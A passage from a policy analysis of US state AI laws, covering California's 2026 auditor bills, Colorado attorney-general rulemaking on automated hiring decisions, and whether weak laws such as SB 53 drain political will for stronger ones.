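California returned to the subject in 2026 with two bills on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Bauer-Kahan originally proposed AB 1405 to enrol AI auditors with the state and let people report their misconduct. McNerney originally proposed SB 813 to have the state recognise private bodies that would certify developers' safety practices. Neither bill, as first proposed, required frontier developers to hire an auditor. Such measures could still make a later audit requirement easier to pass, because they weaken the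 trade associations' complaint that no standards exist for auditors. They would add to the institutions around SB 53 more than to SB 53 itself.

In Colorado, an agency can change what a statute requires without a new vote by the legislature. The attorney general proposed rules under SB 26-189 in August 2026 and later revised them. The proposed rules cover human review, how specific a company's reasons must be, and the disputed meaning of "materially influences".

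All three matter to the warehouse applicant in the earlier example. A rule could limit how often a supermarket chain may refuse a human review on the grounds that it is not "commercially reasonable". A rule requiring specific reasons for a rejection would restore part of what the legislature removed, and businesses could argue that the attorney general has no power to issue such a rule.

The meaning of "materially influences" matters most, since it determines whether the chain has any duties towards the applicant. A company could say that a manager would have rejected her anyway, so the score did not affect the outcome. If the rules allow that argument too readily, Colorado employers will decide for themselves that the law does not cover them, as employers in New York City have. Rulemaking can also narrow a statute, as it did in New York City, where the enforcement agency, not the council,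 tied coverage to the weight of a score.

### Whether a weak law uses up political will

Critics predict the opposite. They argue that once a governor has signed something called an AI safety law, legislators move on and the public thinks the problem is under control. Newsom's office has given them some evidence. When Mission Local asked after the July incident about his veto of SB 1047, his spokesperson replied that the question ignored SB 53, which the governor had signed, and that SB 53 was designed to be updated.

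Safety advocates consider the delay a loss. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have moved state policy forward by about two years, and Calvin thought it could have led to mandatory audits by now. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not consider the work finished. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September he, Bores and the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact. The legislators represent the three states with frontier laws, yet they were asking companies to act voluntarily.

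A weak law can use up the political will for a stronger one only if the stronger one could have passed. A ban on dangerous releases probably could not have passed in California in 2025, because the governor had already vetoed one. The critics have a better case with yearly audits, which passed easily in Illinois.

Civil rights groups in Colorado faced a similar choice when they supported SB 26-189, which did not include the duty of care. Whether they chose well depends on the rules and on whether anyone checks which companies say the act does not apply to them.
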